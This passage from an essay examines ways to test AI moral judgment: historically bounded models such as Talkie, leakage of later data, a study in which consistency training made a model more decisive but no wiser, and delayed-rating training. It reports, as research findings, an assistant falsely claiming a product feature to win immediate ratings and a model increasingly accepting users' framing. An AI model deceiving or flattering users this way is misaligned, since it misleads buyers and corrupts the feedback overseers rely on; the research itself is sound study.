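Asking a modern model to write as if it were living in the past doesn't work well either. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 to continue in the same style. A program that estimates the date of a text most often placed the results in the twenty-first century. Output from a smaller model retrained on passages from the period fooled the program but did not reliably fool people. When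 experts had to pick the real period answer to a question from four options, they chose correctly 56% of the time and chose the retrained model's answer 30% of the time.

A *historically bounded model* is trained only on text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one of the largest, Talkie, which was trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English from before 1931. Its factual forecasts are unimpressive. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that it predicted steamships would link London and New York in ten days in 2026, slower than the liners of 1930, and rated a second world war unlikely.

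Such models exist outside English too. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one trained on pre-modern texts in Classical Chinese. If models from separate traditions reached the same unpopular moral conclusion, we could be more confident that they hadn't copied it.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants guess how an AI model would judge matters such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her. Half guessed Talkie's judgments and half guessed those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Beforehand, participants on average believed that people a century ago cared more about being kind and honest than people do now. After the sessions with Talkie, the average rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7, and participants on average no longer saw a decline. The sessions with GPT-5.5 made little difference.

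This experiment did not test whether Talkie has good moral judgment. But Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for drawing conclusions from such models, and a moral test would have to meet them too:

1. Researchers must say which texts the model learned from and whom they leave out. Old books overrepresent people who could write and find a publisher.
2. Nothing from after the cutoff may enter through any part of the system, including its prompts and its training as a chatbot.
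3. Researchers must specify what the model is asked and how they select its answers, and say how much of this they fixed in advance. Otherwise they may create the contrast they then report.
4. They must say how the model differs, apart from its cutoff, from the one they compare it with. Talkie is also smaller and less capable than GPT-5.5. Levine and colleagues have trained a modern twin with the same design as Talkie, which would make a closer comparison.

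### A moral test for Talkie

To test whether a model's moral judgments can go beyond the opinions of its time, we need a training cutoff with plenty of text before it and plenty of moral change after it. For English, the end of 1930 is a reasonable choice. A cutoff of 1785 would put the model in Bentham's position but give it far less text to learn from, and a cutoff of 2000 would leave little moral change to anticipate.

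Next we need a list of moral questions. Those that pollsters asked early on and have repeated since are a better source than memory, because we mostly remember causes that won. Yakura and colleagues started with about 420 wordings, most of them from old polls, and ended up with twelve questions. They dropped questions of fact, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, and kept words like "wrong" out of the prompts so that the verdict had to come from the model. They also tested each wording, and added "deliberately" to "for a woman to end a pregnancy" because Talkie treated the phrase as a reference to childbirth.

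Talkie and GPT-5.5 give opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. That is useful for studying how people react to the past, but a test of foresight also needs questions on which the dissenters of 1930 lost. Such a test could have 40 questions on which most writers before 1931 took the same side, 20 where the minority later won and 20 where it didn't. A model that always picks the majority view gets 20 right, and so does one that always picks the minority view, so neither score shows foresight. A model that picks the minority view on 14 of the first 20 and only 4 of the second 20 gets 14 + 16 = 30, which is some evidence that it can tell which dissenters would win.

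We also have to fix the scoring date in advance. In Gallup's polls, American support for the death penalty for murder dropped to 42% in 1966, rose to 80% in 1994 and has since fallen to just over half. A model from 1930 that opposed the death penalty would have passed in 1966 and failed in 1994.

Then we have to check whether text from after the cutoff leaked into the training data. Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details about the United Nations. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that their model, which has a 1913 cutoff, had learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to journals that began before 1913. The library's records gave the year a journal started, so later volumes got through the filter.

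Leaks of this kind are rare. When Luo and colleagues asked their model about 1,168 events from after the cutoff, it showed knowledge of less than 1% of them. But the researchers warn that later social values are harder to detect than later facts. An editor's introduction from the 1950s might condemn segregation without mentioning any event that a filter could catch.

Modern values can also enter when developers turn the model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to grade Talkie's answers during this stage, and they acknowledge that this affected its behaviour. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, training their model on answers that contained only words from an old source passage and a short list of words like "the" and "this". For a moral test, we could also put the same questions to the version of Talkie from before chatbot training and see whether any verdicts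 differ.

Even without leaks, the right answer may already be in the training text. By 1930 W. E. B. Du Bois had attacked laws against interracial marriage, and Edward Carpenter had defended love between men. A model that agrees with them may only be repeating what they wrote. We could estimate how many passages take each side, and then train a second copy of the model without the dissenting ones, much as van der Waerden's second edition did without the axiom of choice. Any unpopular verdict that survived would be more impressive. (In fact, Talkie sided with the majority on interracial marriage, on the grounds that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".)

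Bentham's essay on homosexuality was still unpublished in 1930, but his statement of the principle of utility had been in print since 1789. We could vary the test by giving Talkie the principle and asking it to apply it to every question on the list. We would then see whether Talkie reaches Bentham's conclusion about homosexuality and how it does on the other questions. This would test Bentham's method as well as the model.

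A poor result would be hard to interpret because the models are still weak. Luo and colleagues found that Talkie could correctly date and describe only about a third of the pre-cutoff events it was tested on. It is also unclear how well Talkie reflects the views of its time. Yakura and colleagues compared its verdicts on eight questions with the earliest polls they had, from 1936 to 1969, and found that they matched on five. Coin tosses would do at least that well 36% of the time.

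A better model might get 30 of the 40 questions right. It would have predicted later opinion, which isn't the same as judging what is right. A German model with a cutoff of 1925 might have passed a similar test by predicting the opinions of 1938. A model might also predict that women would be treated better because more of them were earning their own money and could soon demand it, without any insight into whether they deserved it. We should therefore ask a model separately what people will think in fifty years and what is right. If its two answers always match, its moral judgments may just be predictions of later opinion.

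We could learn more by giving the model new evidence. Suppose a model's training data ends in 1980, when many doctors still doubted that newborn babies felt pain. We could ask it whether surgeons must give newborns anaesthetic, then show it Anand's 1987 trial. If the trial changes its answer but an equally confident article with no data doesn't, the model is responding to evidence. That is closer to moral learning than a lucky forecast is, though this test works only for judgments that depend on facts.

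### Consistent but no wiser

Consistency is easier to test, because we only have to compare a model's verdicts with each other. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model to argue well about moral dilemmas, hoping it would also judge them well.

They took the dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. A large model picked out situations in which two duties conflict and translated them into logical notation. A program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the 185 dilemmas passed. The training had three steps:

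1. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 argues a dilemma from the standpoint of one of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism. It writes eight answers.
2. The same model compares every pair of answers, 28 in all, and picks the better argument. It sees each pair in both orders, and if its choice depends on the order, the pair counts as a tie.
3. Training makes the kinds of answer that win these comparisons more likely in future.

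The researchers then tried the model on questions from outside the novels.

| Result | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options are in reverse order | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party is telling the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5 | 53.4 |

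The model had become more decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often, and the share of indirect replies to people asking for advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But its judgment was no better, and it was slightly worse on the fables, which come closest to having an answer key.

The first row only loosely limits how often the model could have been wrong. If each dilemma has one right answer out of two, then exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong whenever the verdict changes with the order. When the verdict stays the same, both are right or both are wrong. The error rate could therefore have been anywhere from 7% to 93% before training, and from 3% to 97% after it.

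The second row is a harder test of consistency. The model receives each party's account of the same conflict separately, and in nearly half the cases it judges both parties to be in the right. A model can learn to ignore the order of the options without learning any ethics, because the order has no moral importance. To reach the same verdict from both accounts, it has to discount the way each party tells the story.

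De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest route, accepting whatever the user has assumed. They saw a similar effect when they put four well-chosen examples in the model's prompt instead of training it. The model's verdict changed with order only 2.1% of the time, but the model accepted the user's framing 29% of the time.

The experiment used one small model, with each version trained only once. The model also scored its own acceptance of framing, although a larger model confirmed the increase. More generally, consistency is unlikely to be enough, because the person who thinks we must kill somebody at random now and then could be perfectly consistent.

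### Asking again once people know the outcome

A model that accepts whatever the user assumes may be popular, at least at first. Companies train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people usually give these ratings straight away. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, which the AI system can influence. If a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has the feature you need, you may rate the assistant highly because you haven't yet received the television and found that the feature is missing.

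Their remedy is to delay the rating. The user talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, for instance that the television lacks 8K resolution, and the user rates the assistant only after seeing it. The simulation does not depend on what the assistant said about the product, so exaggerating no longer helps the assistant get a better rating. In training, a larger language model played the part of the user.

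Liang and colleagues also scored each decision directly. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the user paid. A user who pays $1,000 for a television when the cheapest suitable one is $800 scores 0.8.

They then tested two assistants on 200 people, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. At the end of the conversation, people rated the two about equally, averaging 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the first assistant's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The average score for the decisions was −0.16 with the first assistant and 0.43 with the second. The rate of regret, measured by whether buyers returned the product, was 64% with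 the first and 23% with the second.

This is good evidence that delayed ratings make advice more truthful. But Liang and colleagues told the participants what they needed, and the score measured whether they got it at a good price. Fixing the goal in advance made the test fair, as it does when Pinder assesses a concept, but the experiment could not have shown that someone didn't need a new television.

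Moral advice often concerns what to want, and it affects people other than the one who asks. Suppose an AI advises a landlord to evict a family that has fallen behind on rent. A year later, the new tenants are paying on time, and the landlord gives the advice five stars. The payments confirm the forecast about the rent, but neither they nor the rating are evidence that the eviction was fair. We could ask the family for a rating too, but then somebody has to decide how much each rating should count.

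Later ratings can also be misleading when the advice changes what people care about. If an AI system had encouraged Harman's fourteen-year-old to have a baby, she would probably have rated it highly five years later.

Simulating what happens to the evicted family would also be difficult, because a model would have to predict several years of their lives. Liang and colleagues needed only a table of features to find out whether a television had 8K resolution, and they acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more than a simple query.

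### Should he take the keys?

We can use the earlier example of the man whose father has dementia to see which test can check which part of a moral judgment. The AI system advises him to arrange a driving test and, if his father fails, to take the keys even if his father objects. We can divide this recommendation into parts. The figures are invented.

| Part | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
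| Forecast about other people | If the father fails the test and keeps driving, there is a 2% chance that he will seriously injure someone within a year | Compare such forecasts with accident records |
| Forecast about the father | Without the car he will have a hard year, and then he will adapt | Ask people in his position a year later |
| Bias towards the user | The system sides with the son because the son is asking | Let the father tell the story |
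| Bias against old people | The system is stricter with a man of 80 than with a younger driver who is equally dangerous | Change the age and keep the risk the same |
| Value judgment | The danger to strangers matters more than the father's independence | See below |

The forecasts are the easiest part to test, although, like forecasts of rain, they have to be checked over many cases. When people follow the advice, we never find out what would have happened if their fathers had kept driving, so we would need records from places where such drivers keep their licences.

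Consistency tests are best at finding bias. If the system would take the car keys from a man of 80 but not from a boy of 18 who is equally likely to injure someone, some other relevant difference between them must justify the decision. The boy might improve with practice, for example, which is another forecast we can check. If there is no such difference, the system is treating the two unfairly, but the test doesn't show whether it should be stricter with the boy or more lenient with the man.

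People who agree on every forecast could still disagree about the value judgment, but the forecasts let us state it precisely. Taking the keys spares other people a 2% chance of a serious injury and means a hard year for the father. If we simply weigh one against the other, taking the keys is right only when one serious injury is at least as bad as fifty such years. Someone who thinks it is only as bad as twenty should let him keep driving. Others would reject this calculation because they think nobody may expose strangers to such a danger to keep their own independence.

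None of the tests settles this disagreement. If opinions about old people's independence change over the next fifty years, we may learn whether the system predicted the change, but not whether it was an improvement. Asking the father a year later would show how hard the year was, but not how to weigh that hardship against an injury to someone else.

On one view, we can only argue from here on. This fits with Clarke-Doane's claim that even if we knew the moral facts, we would still have to decide what to do. The son can ask the system for its reasons, discuss them with his father and think about similar cases. The system may well raise a consideration that neither of them had thought of. But on this view, being right about accidents gives it no special authority on how much independence is worth.

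Another view is that a system with a good record on the parts we can check deserves some trust on the part we can't. Many bad moral judgments come from false beliefs or self-interest. A system that forecasts well, gives father and son the same answer and changes its mind when the evidence changes has avoided some of the most common causes of error. McGrath accepted that we can distrust defenders of slavery who had money at stake without first settling the moral question. It seems reasonable to give a little extra trust to a system that has passed every test for bias we could think of.

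A good factual record is weaker evidence of good moral judgment when it stands alone. The defenders of slavery were wrong about slavery, but they predicted what would happen to sugar production after abolition better than the abolitionists did.

How much we should trust an adviser with a good record depends on how often advisers with unsound values have one too. Suppose that 80% of advisers with sound values would pass all the tests for accuracy and bias, and that 60% of those with unsound values would. If we start by thinking the two kinds equally likely, passing raises the probability that an adviser has sound values from 50% to 57%, and failing lowers it to 33%. These percentages are invented, and to measure the real ones we would already have to know which advisers have sound values.
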